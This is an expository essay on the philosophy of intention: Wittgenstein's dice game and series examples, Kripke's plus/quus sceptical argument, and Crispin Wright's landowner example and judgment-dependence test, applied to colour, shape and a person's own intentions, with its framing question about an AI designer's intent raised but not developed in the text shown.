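# Judgment-dependent and primitivist accounts of intention, and what they imply about an AI designer's intent

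## The dice game and the sum: what it means to ask whether an intention covers a case

Parents, legislatures and companies that tell an AI system how to behave often give instructions that turn out to bear on situations they never thought about. Philosophers ask whether there was already a fact about what the person giving the instruction intended for such a situation, or whether that person settles the matter only when somebody raises it. Much of the debate starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, and a short note in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) states the problem.

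In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a man asks the narrator to show the children a game, and the narrator teaches them to gamble with dice. The man objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the man must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when he gave the order. He does not answer, but he plainly expects a no. The objection is fair, and most people would accept it as a true remark about the original request, even after learning that dice had never entered the man's head. It is difficult to say what makes the remark true if nothing he thought at the time had anything to do with dice.

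The *content* of an intention is what the person intends to do, and it settles what would count as fulfilling the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who intends to see Sartre's play *No Exit* at the Hopewell Theatre on Wednesday. Going to the Hopewell that day fulfils the intention, and staying at home to grade logic exams does not. A *general intention* has content that covers every case of some kind, such as an intention to answer every email on receipt. An *unconsidered case* is a situation that an instruction might apply to but that its author never thought about, as the man never thought about dice. *Determinate intent* is intent that settles what fulfils it in the case at hand, whether or not anyone knows the answer.

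A person may have no determinate intent about some of the cases he never considered. Wittgenstein put the dice note in the middle of a discussion of the word "game", where he argues that nobody has drawn a boundary around what the word applies to. We cannot say where games stop, and he denies that this is ignorance, because there is no line to know about. If someone else now drew a sharp one, he could not accept it as the line he had always wanted, since he had not wanted one. He also imagines standing in a city square, pointing, and saying "Stand roughly there". A friend who stops half a pace from the spot has done as he asked, and one who wanders into the next street has not, though the speaker had considered neither case. If the friend stops four paces away, there may be no answer as to whether he has done what was asked. The request for a game is probably similar. It rules out dicing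 for money, but the man may have had no intent either way about a card game played for matchsticks.

### Plus and quus

Arithmetic is a harder test because it has no blurred edges of that kind. Wittgenstein describes a teacher who trains a pupil to write out number series and checks his work up to 1000. Told to continue the series "+2" beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. He thinks he is going on in the same way, and has understood the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". The teacher protests that when he gave the order, he already knew that 1002 should come after 1000.

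Wittgenstein lets the teacher say he already knew that 1002 should follow 1000, but warns him about the words "know" and "mean". The teacher probably did not think of that step when he gave the order, and if he did, he did not think of the step from 1866 to 1868. His claim to have known means something like "If anyone had asked me then, I would have said 1002." Wittgenstein compares it with a man's claim that he would have jumped into the water if someone else had fallen in. He rejects the picture of a mind that, in giving the order, flew ahead and took every step in advance.

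The American philosopher Saul Kripke built a sceptical problem out of these passages in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He offered it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and did not endorse it himself. Suppose that a woman has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that she ought to have said 5. He has no quarrel with her arithmetic, since 125 is indeed the sum of 68 and 57. His suggestion is that in the past she never meant addition by "plus" or "+". She meant a different function, "quus", for which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's formula:

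x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same result for every sum she has ever done. If she meant quus by "plus" and wants to keep using the word as she always has, the right answer to this new question is 5.

Kripke calls the suggestion wild and has no doubt that it is false. But he says that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and we should be able to say which. The problem does not depend on numbers. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen retells Kripke's example of a person who sees a table at the foot of the Eiffel Tower for the first time. Perhaps by "table" this person always meant "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is. People learning the word "table" do not usually think about the Eiffel Tower.

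The woman's past use of "plus" cannot rule out quus, because the list of sums she has done is finite and more than one function fits any finite list. Something she once thought might rule it out, but Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, explains why it would have to be a general thought, one that bears on all sums at once. A remembered image, or a sum she once imagined doing, only adds one item to the finite list. She might recall having told herself that to add two numbers you count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic will then ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which matches counting except that it yields 5 for a heap made by combining two others if either held 57 or more marbles. The sceptic can ask the same question about the words in any rule she cites for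 "count".

Wright also observes that whether such a general thought ever occurred to someone is largely a matter of luck, and that people's confidence about what they meant does not seem to depend on that luck. In the dice game, the man's objection would have been just as fair if he had never thought "nothing unsuitable for children". Even if he had thought it, one could still ask what he took "unsuitable" to include.

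The remaining idea is the one Wittgenstein left the teacher with, that whether an intention covers a case depends on what the person would have said. A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is disposed to shatter when a rock hits it, even if no rock ever does. On this proposal, the woman meant plus because she would have answered 125 if asked at any time in the past. Kripke has several objections.

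One problem is that her dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits every answer she would ever give. A defender can reply that she would give the right sum if she had a larger brain and a much longer life. Kripke answers that nobody knows what she would do then; she might go mad. If the defender says instead that she would give the sum if she could carry out her *intentions* about large numbers, he has assumed what he was trying to explain.

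Mistakes are a problem too. Someone may have a settled tendency to answer 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6. We want to say that she means plus and gets it wrong, but a theory that defines what she means by what she answers implies that she means some other function and gets it right. Kripke thinks nearly all the objections to such a theory come down to one: a disposition concerns what she will say, while meaning plus concerns what she ought to say.

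Despite these objections, Verheggen reports that much of the writing since 1982 has tried to rescue the appeal to dispositions. One recent defender, Henry Jackman, argues that the simple reply (she would have given the sum if anyone had asked) can stand if we interpret a speaker's usage as a whole instead of matching each word with its own small set of dispositions. Verheggen concludes that many of the issues are as unresolved as they were when Kripke raised them. The dice game raises an extra worry. The man would no doubt have said no to dice if the narrator had asked, but he might have said it for a reason that first came to him on hearing the question. His answer would then be a new decision and poor evidence of what he had intended before.

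Kripke considers other candidates, including a mental image, a distinctive feeling of meaning plus, and the greater simplicity of addition. He quickly dismisses the idea that meaning plus is a primitive state that consists in nothing else. Since every candidate fails, the sceptic concludes that nobody has ever meant anything by any word. Kripke calls that conclusion insane and intolerable, and some philosophers have hoped to avoid it by holding that a community's agreement fixes what words mean.

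### Whether there is a fact

Kripke's sceptic grants the woman perfect recall of everything she has ever done, said, thought or felt, and claims that she still cannot justify "I meant plus". *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) contrasts him with someone who doubts our knowledge of other minds, and who thinks that there may well be facts there beyond our powers to know. Kripke's sceptic removes every limit on the woman's powers and lets her inspect all the facts about her past. If he is right that she still cannot justify her claim, there is no hidden evidence left to find, and the only remaining conclusion is that there was no fact about what she meant. We could not then answer him by saying that she meant plus even though nobody can prove it. Nor would the narrator be any better able to tell what the man meant by his request if he could see everything in the man's mind.

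Hannah Ginsborg disagrees with this reading in part. She thinks the sceptic's opening move is about knowledge. The sceptic argues that the woman cannot show that 125 is the right way to go on from her earlier answers, so she does not understand "plus", and so she means nothing by it. Alexander Miller defends the usual view that the talk of justification is a dramatic device the argument does not need. They disagree about how the argument reaches its conclusion, which on both readings is a claim about whether anyone means anything.

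Kripke's examples are about words, but the problem also applies to intentions. Some philosophers hold that words get their meaning from speakers' thoughts and intentions, and others that thoughts get their content from language. Boghossian argues that on either view, if there are no facts about what words mean, there are none about the content of thoughts, and vice versa. The sceptic's argument applies to anything that has conditions of correctness, and an intention has those because some acts fulfil it and others do not.

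An answer to Kripke would not fully settle the dice game. Addition yields a result for every pair of numbers, so showing that the woman meant plus settles 68 + 57 and every other sum. But even if the man definitely meant *game* by "game", the case of the matchsticks may still be undecided.

### Coverage, knowledge and action

Three questions about the man's request are easy to run together.

- Coverage: did his intention already exclude dicing for money, at the moment when he spoke?
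- Knowledge: could anyone have known that it did, whether the narrator, the man himself or some better-informed observer?
- Action: would someone who knew have taught the children a different game?

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. The request may exclude dice even though the narrator cannot tell, because he is new to the household and its views on gambling. He may also know what the man wants and get out the dice anyway because he thinks it will be funny. The man himself can fail to do what he intends. Similarly, Boghossian holds that when a person means something by an expression, there is a fact about whether she has applied it correctly, but no guarantee that she will.

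An observer can know what someone intended about a case only if that person had an intention about it. If the man had no intent either way about card games for matchsticks, no amount of information about him could have revealed one. An observer might still predict accurately what he would say when asked, but that would not be knowledge of what he had intended when he made the request.

What it means to ask whether an intention covers a case depends on what kind of fact an intention is, and philosophers who reject the sceptic's conclusion disagree about that. Crispin Wright answers Kripke by appealing to what people ordinarily know about their own intentions. He holds that intentions are *judgment-dependent*, meaning that a person's judgments about what she intends, when she forms them under good conditions, partly make it true that she intends it. Colin McGinn and Paul Boghossian defend *primitivism*,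 the view that facts about content are real and cannot be reduced to other kinds of facts, such as facts about behaviour, dispositions or brain states.

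## The landowner and the trespassers: Wright's claim that intentions reach cases nobody has thought of

Near the end of his 1984 paper on Kripke, Wright uses an example to show how an intention can cover cases that its owner has never considered. A landowner intends to prosecute, at the earliest possible date, anyone who trespasses on his land. He does not know who will trespass, but his intention may require him to do any number of different things. If a poacher comes, he has to prosecute the poacher, and if a rambler cuts across a field, he has to prosecute the rambler. This holds as long as he remembers the intention, still wants to fulfil it and is right about what is going on around him.

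Wright compares the intention with a general statement, "all F are G", which logicians can write like this:

(x)(Fx → Gx)

The formula means that anything that is F is also G. Let F stand for trespassing on the land, and G for being someone the landowner is to prosecute. The formula and the premise that the poacher is F together entail that the poacher is G, and the same goes for the rambler if she is F. There is one such consequence for every F, and nobody is puzzled that a short formula can have so many. Wright thinks the landowner's intention is no more puzzling, if we accept that it has a general content and that he knows this content without inference.

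Kripke dismissed the suggestion that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, partly because he could not see how a state of a finite mind could give directions for infinitely many sums. Wright allows that this may be a good question, but complains that Kripke leaves the impression that nobody has any idea what such a state might be, although we all credit ourselves with states of this kind whenever we say what we intend to do.

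### Remembering rain

Wright thinks that understanding a word is something like an ability to keep one's use of it within certain limits. He agrees with Kripke that neither a special feeling nor a disposition can explain this understanding.

He also considers a reply that he finds unsatisfactory. Scientists only ever have finite evidence, yet they can reasonably prefer some general hypotheses to others, although philosophers disagree about why. Perhaps the woman who said 125 could likewise treat her past sums as evidence and conclude that plus explains them better than quus does. But people do not find out what they mean by looking for the best explanation of what they have said so far. If there is a fact about what she meant, she ought to have an easier way of knowing it.

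Wright's own reply starts from the sceptic's rule that the woman must prove what she meant from other kinds of facts, without assuming that she already knows what she meant. When she cites her instructions about counting marbles, the sceptic objects that she is assuming she knows what "count" meant, which is the kind of knowledge he has called into question.

Wright applies the same rule to a claim about perception. Someone says that he saw it raining yesterday. A sceptic lets him produce any evidence, provided he does not assume that people ever know what they formerly perceived. He therefore can't say that he remembers seeing the rain. He can say only that he seems to remember it, and point to damp ground, other people's testimony, newspapers and the records of the meteorological office. All of that is compatible with his not having seen any rain. The sceptic concludes that there is no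 fact about what the man perceived yesterday. Since the same argument can be run tomorrow about today, the sceptic also concludes that there is no fact about what the man perceives now. The argument works for everyone, so on this reasoning nobody has any perceptual knowledge.

Hardly anyone would accept this. Wright says the mistake is to assume that a person must infer what he saw from something else he knows. If he knew at the time, without inference, that he was seeing rain, he can now simply remember that he saw it. Likewise, the woman can remember that she meant plus if she knew at the time, without inference, what she meant.

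The parallel does not prove that she knew it in that way. Some knowledge of the past depends on inference, and there the sceptic's rule may be fair. A man who says that his neighbour was unhappy last week, for example, ought to have some evidence. Wright argues that Kripke's sceptic has given no reason to think that knowledge of one's own meaning depends on inference too. He then gives some reasons to think it does not, all drawn from what people ordinarily know about their intentions.

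We do many things on purpose without thinking about them, especially things we are good at. An experienced driver changes gear intentionally, and if a passenger had asked her beforehand whether she intended to, she would have said yes at once, though she had not been thinking about gears. It is also odd to ask someone how he knows what he intends when he has just told you. If he had inferred it, he ought to be able to answer.

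The argument that Wright calls decisive concerns people who did have relevant thoughts when they formed an intention. Suppose the landowner was thinking about poachers, solicitors and lunch when he formed his. To work out his intention from these thoughts, he would first have to know which of them to consult. He can pick out the thoughts that express his intention only because he already knows what he intends.

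Wittgenstein describes something similar in the *Philosophical Investigations*. A man is interrupted in mid-sentence and later asked whether he still knows what he was going to say. He does, though he had not finished the sentence silently in his head. The few details he remembers of the moment would fit other continuations equally well, but he remembers what he was going to say without choosing among them. Wittgenstein compares the details to a snapshot in which only a hand, a bit of a face and a hat are visible, though the man seems to know for certain what the whole picture shows.

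The woman can now answer the sceptic by recalling that she intended to use "plus" to give the sum of any two numbers. The sceptic will say that "sum" is open to odd interpretations too, and Wright grants that this is true of any words she might choose. But she knows what she intends without having to interpret a description of it, and that is how she can tell whether a description fits.

### What the reply assumes

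Wright describes the ordinary notion of intention and claims only that the sceptic's argument is powerless against it. He says that the notion has problems and could even be "radically incoherent". The sceptic must rule out every candidate for his proof to work, and he has not ruled out a general intention. Wright's reply is therefore enough to stop the proof, but it would not persuade someone who already doubted that the landowner's state of mind could have any bearing on next June's rambler.

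Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, accepts the reply to Kripke, though he thinks it needs more defending than Wright supposes. He calls the proposal the Intention View, on which people follow a rule by forming a general intention to keep to it and then acting on that intention. Many philosophers picture thinking as the use of symbols in an inner language. If these symbols get their meaning because the thinker follows rules for using them, the Intention View is circular, because she needs intentions to follow rules, but she cannot have intentions until her inner symbols mean something, and they cannot mean anything until she follows rules. Boghossian escapes the circle by denying that inner symbols get their meaning in this way. Ordinary people have no access to any such symbols, and for all they know there are none, so it makes little sense to say that they follow rules for using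 them.

Another difficulty is that people follow rules they cannot state. Most of us follow some moral rules but would find it hard to say whether we judge actions by their consequences, by duties that hold whatever the consequences, or by a muddle of the two. If these rules were the contents of our intentions, and we knew our intentions as well as Wright says, we should find it easier to say. Boghossian suggests that a defender could appeal to tacit intentions, which a person has without ever spelling them out, but he says that nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of them. The trespasser example avoids this difficulty because the landowner can say what he intends. The man in the dice game would probably have found it much harder to state his rule about which games are suitable for children. Boghossian eventually gives up the Intention View for a different reason, which is that applying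 a general intention to a case seems to require an inference.

### Knowing an intention that has no end

If the reply works, it leaves Wright with a problem he considers more important than the sceptic's. The landowner can tell us, without needing evidence, that he intends to prosecute every trespasser, and we give his word special weight unless we suspect that he is lying or misspoke. Few of us would give the same weight to a man's claim that he is not conceited. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wright (2000) describes people's impressions of their own mental states, in a basic class of cases, as both groundless and authoritative. He takes the central problem of self-knowledge to be how they can be both.

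An old answer, going back to Descartes, is that each of us has a kind of inner view of his own mind. That may sound plausible for a headache, but if the landowner knew his intention by looking inward, and it covered every possible trespasser, he would apparently have to find them all in there. Wright calls this a mythology, and admits that the ordinary notion of intention makes it a constant temptation. He does not think we can simply drop that notion, because we could then answer the sceptic only by going back to dispositions. A satisfactory account has to explain how people know their own intentions with authority and without inference, but without supposing that their minds contain endless detail.

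Boghossian agrees that the problem is real and gives an example that makes it harder. Doron says that he wants to play chess. We believe him, although he hasn't run through the rules in his head. If he sits down at the board and doesn't understand the rules, we stop believing that he wanted to play chess. His *avowal*, his sincere statement of his own present state of mind, has the authority of a report on something he is aware of now. But it can later prove false, just as a claim to be able to swim can prove false when the speaker gets into the water.

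Wittgenstein had used chess for a similar purpose in the *Philosophical Investigations*. He asks where the connection lies between the words "Let's play a game of chess" and all the rules of the game, and answers that it lies in the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the daily practice of playing it. On this view, a person who wants a game doesn't have to have the rules in mind at that moment, because they already belong to the game. This helps to explain how a brief thought can have so much content, but not why we should take Doron's word that he wants chess. Wright later answered that a person's judgments about his own intentions partly make it true that he has them.

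### "I meant you to do this in this case"

Wright ends his paper with a remark from section 692 of the *Investigations*. Wittgenstein asks whether someone can correctly say that when he gave a rule he meant the other person to do a certain thing in a certain case, even if he did not think of that case at all. Wittgenstein answers that of course he can, because meaning something is not the same as thinking of it. In the next section, a teacher says that he surely means his pupil to write a particular number at the hundredth place of a series. Wittgenstein agrees, and adds that calling meaning a mental activity is as misleading as speaking of the activity of butter when its price goes up.

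The rambler therefore cannot excuse herself with the common objection that the landowner had never thought of her, or of ramblers in general. He can truthfully tell her that he meant people like her too. But a person can also say "I meant you to do this in this case" and be wrong, or be making it up on the spot, and Wright's claim gives us no way to recognize when this happens.

In the line after Wright's quotation stops, Wittgenstein asks how we are to judge whether someone meant such-and-such. We can judge this, he answers, from the fact that, for example, the teacher has mastered a certain technique in arithmetic and algebra and has taught the series in the usual way. These are facts about the teacher's training and teaching, not thoughts he had when he gave the rule.

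In an earlier passage, Wittgenstein has a teacher say he meant that the pupil should write the next but one number after every number, and that all the steps follow from that. Wittgenstein replies that what follows from that sentence, at any given stage, is exactly what is in question, and that it would be almost more correct to speak of a new decision at every stage. The same question arises for the comparison with "all F are G". From that generalization, the landowner can infer that if the rambler is F then she is G, but not that she is F. In arithmetic a shared technique fills this gap, since anyone with the usual training agrees that 1002 comes after 1000, but whether it can be filled for trespassers depends on the trespasser.

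### The man on stilts and the drone

Suppose the landowner formed his intention in 1984, and the next summer a circus performer walks across the lower field on stilts without permission. The landowner had never imagined such a thing, but the performer is undoubtedly trespassing, and the intention undoubtedly covers him. It would be absurd for the performer to argue that walking on stilts is a new kind of case that the landowner must now decide.

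Forty years later, a neighbour stands on the public road and flies a small camera drone over the same field at treetop height. The landowner had not thought about this in 1984 either. But in this case it is doubtful whether anyone has trespassed, and the general form of the landowner's intention does not settle the question. We cannot infer anything about the neighbour from "All F are G" until we know whether he is F. We also cannot infer that the landowner intended to leave him alone.

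Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, separates the question of which rule a person has been following from the question of what that rule requires of him in the case before him. He points out that a person can use a rule of the form "if this happens, do that" only if he can already judge whether this has happened. We may be certain that the landowner intended to prosecute trespassers and still be unable to say whether the neighbour is one.

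Whether the landowner had a definite intention about the drone depends on what he meant by "trespass". If he meant whatever the law counts as trespass, and the law has an answer about drones, then his intention may have a definite result that he could not have stated himself and would have to learn from a solicitor. If he meant it in the everyday sense of coming onto his land uninvited, there may be no answer. He would then have had no determinate intent about the drone, much as lawmakers may have had no settled aim about a machine that nobody had yet built. When he decides what to do about the neighbour, he will add to his intention, and Wittgenstein's phrase about a new decision will be literally true. Wright leaves room for this in 1984, when he speaks of the determinacy of what fulfils an intention "when it is determinate".

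A nine-year-old climbs the fence to fetch a ball. She is plainly a trespasser, but the landowner doesn't want to take her to court. He may have changed his mind, in which case his original intention covered her but he no longer wants to carry it out. Or he may say that he never meant to include children. If that is true, "anyone who trespasses" was a poor description of what he intended, and he is correcting the description without changing the intention. On Wright's account, people know what they intend and judge the words by that knowledge, so they can make such corrections.

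It is harder to say whether he is reporting an exception that was there all along or creating one as he speaks. Wittgenstein asks a similar question about a man in pain who says "It'll stop soon" while somebody nearby is tuning a piano. Asked later whether he was thinking of the pain or the piano, the man says the piano. Wittgenstein asks whether the man is observing a connection that already existed between his words and the piano or making one by giving this answer, and whether we can't say both.

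## The colour and the shape of a surface: Wright's test for facts that judgment constitutes

When the man says that he was thinking of the piano, he may be reporting a fact or helping to create it. Socrates raises a similar question in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. He and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, and he asks whether the gods love these acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Two people who gave opposite answers could still agree about which acts are pious and which the gods love, and disagree only about which fact explains the other.

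Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast. On the view he associates with Socrates, an act is pious because of what it is like, and the gods are good at noticing. On the view he associates with Euthyphro, the gods' love makes it pious. (Plato's Euthyphro does not understand the question at first, and once Socrates has explained it he agrees that the gods love pious acts because they are pious.)

Human judgments can likewise either track or determine the *extension* of a concept, which is everything that falls under it. The extension of "red", for example, is all the red things. Our judgments *track* an extension if they detect what already belongs to it, and *determine* it if they settle what belongs. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) give fashion as a plausible example of determining. Some things are fashionable and others are not, but which ones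 are fashionable seems to depend on how certain people respond to them.

Wright's main examples are colour and shape. Philosophers since John Locke have called colours secondary qualities, which depend on how things appear to us, and shapes primary qualities, which do not. Wright set out a test for the difference in *Moral Values, Projection and Secondary Qualities* (1988) and developed it in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). He calls facts that pass this test judgment-dependent.

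The direction of explanation matters because if judgments determine the facts, their reliability is no mystery. Mathematicians, for example, are usually right about numbers, yet on one common view numbers have no location and no effects, so it is hard to see how anyone could detect facts about them. Piazza (2011), in *An Epistemology for the Platonist?*, discusses a proposal by John Divers and Alexander Miller that mathematicians' best judgments constitute the truths of arithmetic. Piazza argues that arithmetic does not pass Wright's test, but if it did, the puzzle would disappear. Wright hopes to explain in the same way why people are such good authorities on their own intentions.

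### The chameleon in the dark

Wright lets only judgments that people form under favourable conditions, which he calls the *C-conditions*, settle the colour of a thing. The surface must be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must know which object is in question, look at it attentively, have normal eyesight and a clear head, and understand the colour word. She must also have no doubt that she meets these conditions. A *best judgment* is one she forms under the C-conditions.

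Wright first connects judgments with facts in what he calls the basic equation:

x is F ↔ (C → S judges that x is F)

F is a quality such as red, S is any observer, C stands for "the C-conditions hold", and the double arrow means "if and only if". The part in brackets concerns what S would judge if the conditions held, even if they do not hold now. A tomato in a closed fridge is therefore red if and only if an attentive person with normal eyesight would judge it red in good light.

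This works for tomatoes, which do not change colour when someone takes them out of the fridge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes a case where it fails. A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room, and it will turn green to match the carpet if someone switches on the light. It is red now, but the C-conditions include good light, so an observer under those conditions would judge it green. The left side of the equation for red is therefore true while the right side is false. The equation for green also fails, because it implies that the chameleon is already green in the dark.

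Nobody in this story has misjudged anything. The equations fail because the light that the observer needs in order to judge the colour also changes it. Mark Johnston, who coined the term "response-dependent" for concepts tied to human responses, calls this the problem of altering. Wright deals with it by moving the C-conditions to the front, which gives the *provisional equation*:

C → (x is F ↔ S judges that x is F)

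Each equation has the form "if the C-conditions hold, then x is F if and only if S judges that x is F". Once the light is on, the chameleon is green and the observer judges that it is, so the equation for green is correct. The equation for red is also correct, because the chameleon is no longer red and she does not judge that it is. Neither equation implies anything about the chameleon's colour in the dark.

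### Four requirements

Both sides of the Euthyphro contrast can accept the provisional equation for red, since it implies only that colours and best judgments match. Wright therefore adds four requirements. If the equation meets them all, he concludes that best judgments determine which things are red.

The equation must be knowable *a priori*, which means that anyone who has the concept can see that it is true just by thinking about it. As Piazza explains, if our judgments only track colours, they succeed because our eyes and our surroundings happen to suit each other, and we would need experience to tell us that they succeed. If our best judgments determine colours, we can know that the two agree just by reflecting on how they are connected. Wright thinks that red meets this requirement. Anyone who understands the word knows, without having heard of any equation, that red things look red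 to normal people in good light, although she still has to look at a particular tomato to find out its colour. Philip Pettit, who has a related theory of colour concepts, says that such formulas belong to theorists, who use them to describe how ordinary speakers apply colour words and correct mistakes.

Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, doubts that equations of Wright's kind are knowable a priori. He grants that we might know a priori that red things tend to cause a certain sensation, if the concept of red is the concept of a tendency to cause it. But Wright's equation mentions the judgment that a thing is *red*. The concept of red cannot be the concept of a tendency to make people judge that things are red, because it would then contain itself. Yates suspects that we could know any equation that is circular in this way only from experience, in which case nothing would pass Wright's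 test, not even colour. Wright replies to the charge of circularity that he is asking how being red is related to being judged red, not defining "red". This reply is fair but does not explain how we know the equation a priori.

The C-conditions must also be *substantial*. In Yates's example of conditions that are not, a thing is square if and only if it would look square, in conditions conducive to judging shape correctly by sight, to people capable of identifying shapes accurately by sight. We can know this a priori, but only because it amounts to the claim that people who get shapes right get shapes right. We could write a similar equation for any subject on which people are ever correct, whether their judgments determine the facts or merely track them. Wright's conditions for colour have no such "whatever it takes" clause. They specify daylight and normal eyesight, where "normal" means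 statistically typical and not ideal, and nothing in their wording guarantees that a person who meets them will be right.

The C-conditions must also be *independent* of the facts in question. If we required an object to keep the same colour while the observer looks at it, we would be assuming that it had a colour before she formed her best judgment, and so that something other than that judgment settled what the colour was. Wright's conditions for red omit this requirement, since a single good look is usually enough. They do require the observer to have the concept of red, but she can have the concept without knowing the colour of any particular thing.

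Johnston thinks that Wright's account relies on the assumption anyway. In the version of his argument that *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* reports, a belief can settle whether a tomato is red only if the belief already has a content, and it has a content only if something already fixes what would make it true. Refusing to define "red" helps Wright here too. He does not claim that people first have contentless beliefs and then create colours out of them. But Johnston's objection is about the order of determination, and a critic may still ask how a judgment can determine what counts as red if people must understand "red" to make the judgment.

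Even if an equation meets these three requirements, something other than judgments determining the facts may better explain why it does. Wright adds a fourth requirement, the *extremal condition*, to rule out such cases. His example is pain, which meets the first three requirements but fails the fourth. We can know a priori that if a woman has the concepts she needs to judge that she is in pain, then she is in pain if and only if she judges that she is. The condition that she has those concepts is substantial, and it does not presuppose that anyone is in pain. But her judgment does not put her in pain. When she has toothache, she judges correctly because she is directly aware of the pain and, on Wright's view, cannot be mistaken about it. A baby with earache is in pain without judging anything.

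A tomato's colour is not a sensation, so the observer's awareness of her own sensations cannot explain the equation for red in the same way. The best explanation Wright finds is that best judgments determine colour, so he concludes that red passes the test.

Johnston's further objection would disqualify colour after all. John believes that the tomato is red because it *is* red, and this is an ordinary causal explanation. Suppose we know a priori that a thing is red if and only if people in good conditions would judge it red. Johnston holds that we should then be able to substitute one phrase for the other in the explanation. But saying that John believes the tomato is red because he would believe it in good conditions does not explain his belief.

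This argument assumes that phrases we know a priori to be equivalent can replace each other in any explanation, but they can't always. A man is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man, but he is not a bachelor because he is a bachelor. The bachelor explanation is not causal, however, and John's belief has a cause, so Wright's defenders still need to say why the substitution should fail in John's case too.

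### Pear-shaped and square

Much as with colour, the C-conditions for judging whether something is pear-shaped require the observer to have a plain view, normal eyesight and her full attention. But Wright also requires her to look from a sufficient variety of positions, because a pear looks round from below and a square table top looks like a trapezium from the doorway.

Walking round the object takes time, and the object must not change shape while she does so. If someone squeezes a lump of clay between her first look and her last, she may judge it to have a shape that it never had. We could add the condition that the object keeps its shape, but then we would be assuming that it had one before she formed her best judgment, and the equation for "pear-shaped" would no longer meet the requirement of independence.

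Wright suggests that several people could avoid this problem by looking at the object from different sides at the same moment and pooling their reports, so that it would not have to keep its shape over time. But he thinks shape still fails the test, because we do not settle what is square by looks alone. A square has four equal sides and four right angles, and we can measure these. If a tile looks square to everyone but measures two centimetres longer than it is wide, we conclude that it is not square.

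Few real objects are perfectly square, so the test has to concern things that are approximately square. If we spell that out in terms of measurement, the provisional equation becomes:

C → (S judges that x is approximately square ↔ correct measurement would find x's sides approximately equal and its angles approximately right)

People who look carefully generally agree with people who measure carefully. Wright calls this agreement a "deep fact of experience", and nobody could discover it merely by thinking about what "square" means. We can imagine eyes, or a kind of light, that would make square tiles look oblong to every careful observer. The equation is therefore not knowable a priori, and best judgments about shape only track the facts.

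Instruments that measure colour extend our visual judgments, because their standard scales derive from experiments in which people with normal vision matched coloured lights. Even when a paint manufacturer trusts an instrument over his own eyes, he isn't using a standard separate from visual judgment, as he would be if he checked squareness with a ruler.

Wright also applies the test to the moral judgment that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. The person judging must consider Jones's motives and the consequences he could have foreseen, without mistakes of fact or logic. She must also have the right moral principles or sensibilities, because we would not trust a callous judge. But we cannot say whose principles are right without assuming some moral facts, so the C-conditions are not independent. They are not substantial either, because having the right principles comes close to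 having whatever it takes to judge correctly.

It is unclear what follows when a subject fails in this way. Piazza holds that unavoidable dependence on the facts in question shows that best judgments do not determine them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats moral values as neither primary nor secondary qualities. Piazza also worries that no subject could meet both the substance and independence requirements, though he finally allows that some might.

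### Seeming red and being red

On Wright's account, judgments determine colour, but there is still plenty of room for mistakes because not every judgment counts. Here he agrees with Wittgenstein, who remarks in the *Philosophical Investigations* that where whatever seems right to someone is right, we cannot talk about "right" at all.

Suppose a shopper buys a coat that looks black under the shop's lamps, then finds in daylight that it is navy. Her judgment in the shop was not a best judgment, so it did not determine the coat's colour. The judgment of someone who is colour-blind or not paying attention does not determine it either. Other people can check the lighting and test her eyesight, and she cannot bring about the C-conditions just by judging that they hold. Wright therefore denies that judgment-dependence leaves us with "no such thing as an object's real colour".

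The case is harder when everybody's judgments change together. Yates imagines that surgeons alter all normal people overnight, so that whatever caused red sensations yesterday causes green ones today, and vice versa. If colour depends on how things look to normal people at the time, then grass has turned red and post boxes have turned green, though nothing has happened to either. Many philosophers reject this description and would say that the grass is still green but now looks red.

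Wright can agree with them, because his account relies on the judgments of typical observers as they actually are, in conditions that are actually typical. If we all became colour-blind, he says, colours need not have changed, since people with eyesight like ours today would still judge them as we do now. The same reply applies to Yates's surgery example. Yates does not share the intuition that makes this reply necessary, at least for colours. He is less sure about moral values, where rejecting the intuition would mean that cruelty to animals became good if everyone came to approve of it.

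## The intention to go shopping: Wright's test applied to a person's own intentions

Jones says, "I intend to go shopping." He hasn't inspected anything in good light, and he would be puzzled if we asked him for evidence, but unless we have some reason for doubt we believe him. In 1989, in a paper on Noam Chomsky's linguistics, Wright proposed that Jones's judgment deserves this trust for much the same reason as a careful observer's judgment about the colour of a tomato: it helps to make it so. The provisional equation is:

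C → (Jones intends to go shopping ↔ Jones judges that he intends to go shopping)

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the C-conditions all concern Jones's state of mind. He must grasp the concepts of intending and shopping. He must attend to the question of what he intends, and not mistake a hope or a fear for an intention. He must also not be deceiving himself.

On Wright's account, anyone with normal eyesight can form a best judgment about a tomato, but only Jones can form one about Jones's intentions. Hossein Khani's *Intention and Judgment-Dependence* contrasts this view with some philosophers' reading of Donald Davidson, on which an interpreter's judgments fix what a person intends.

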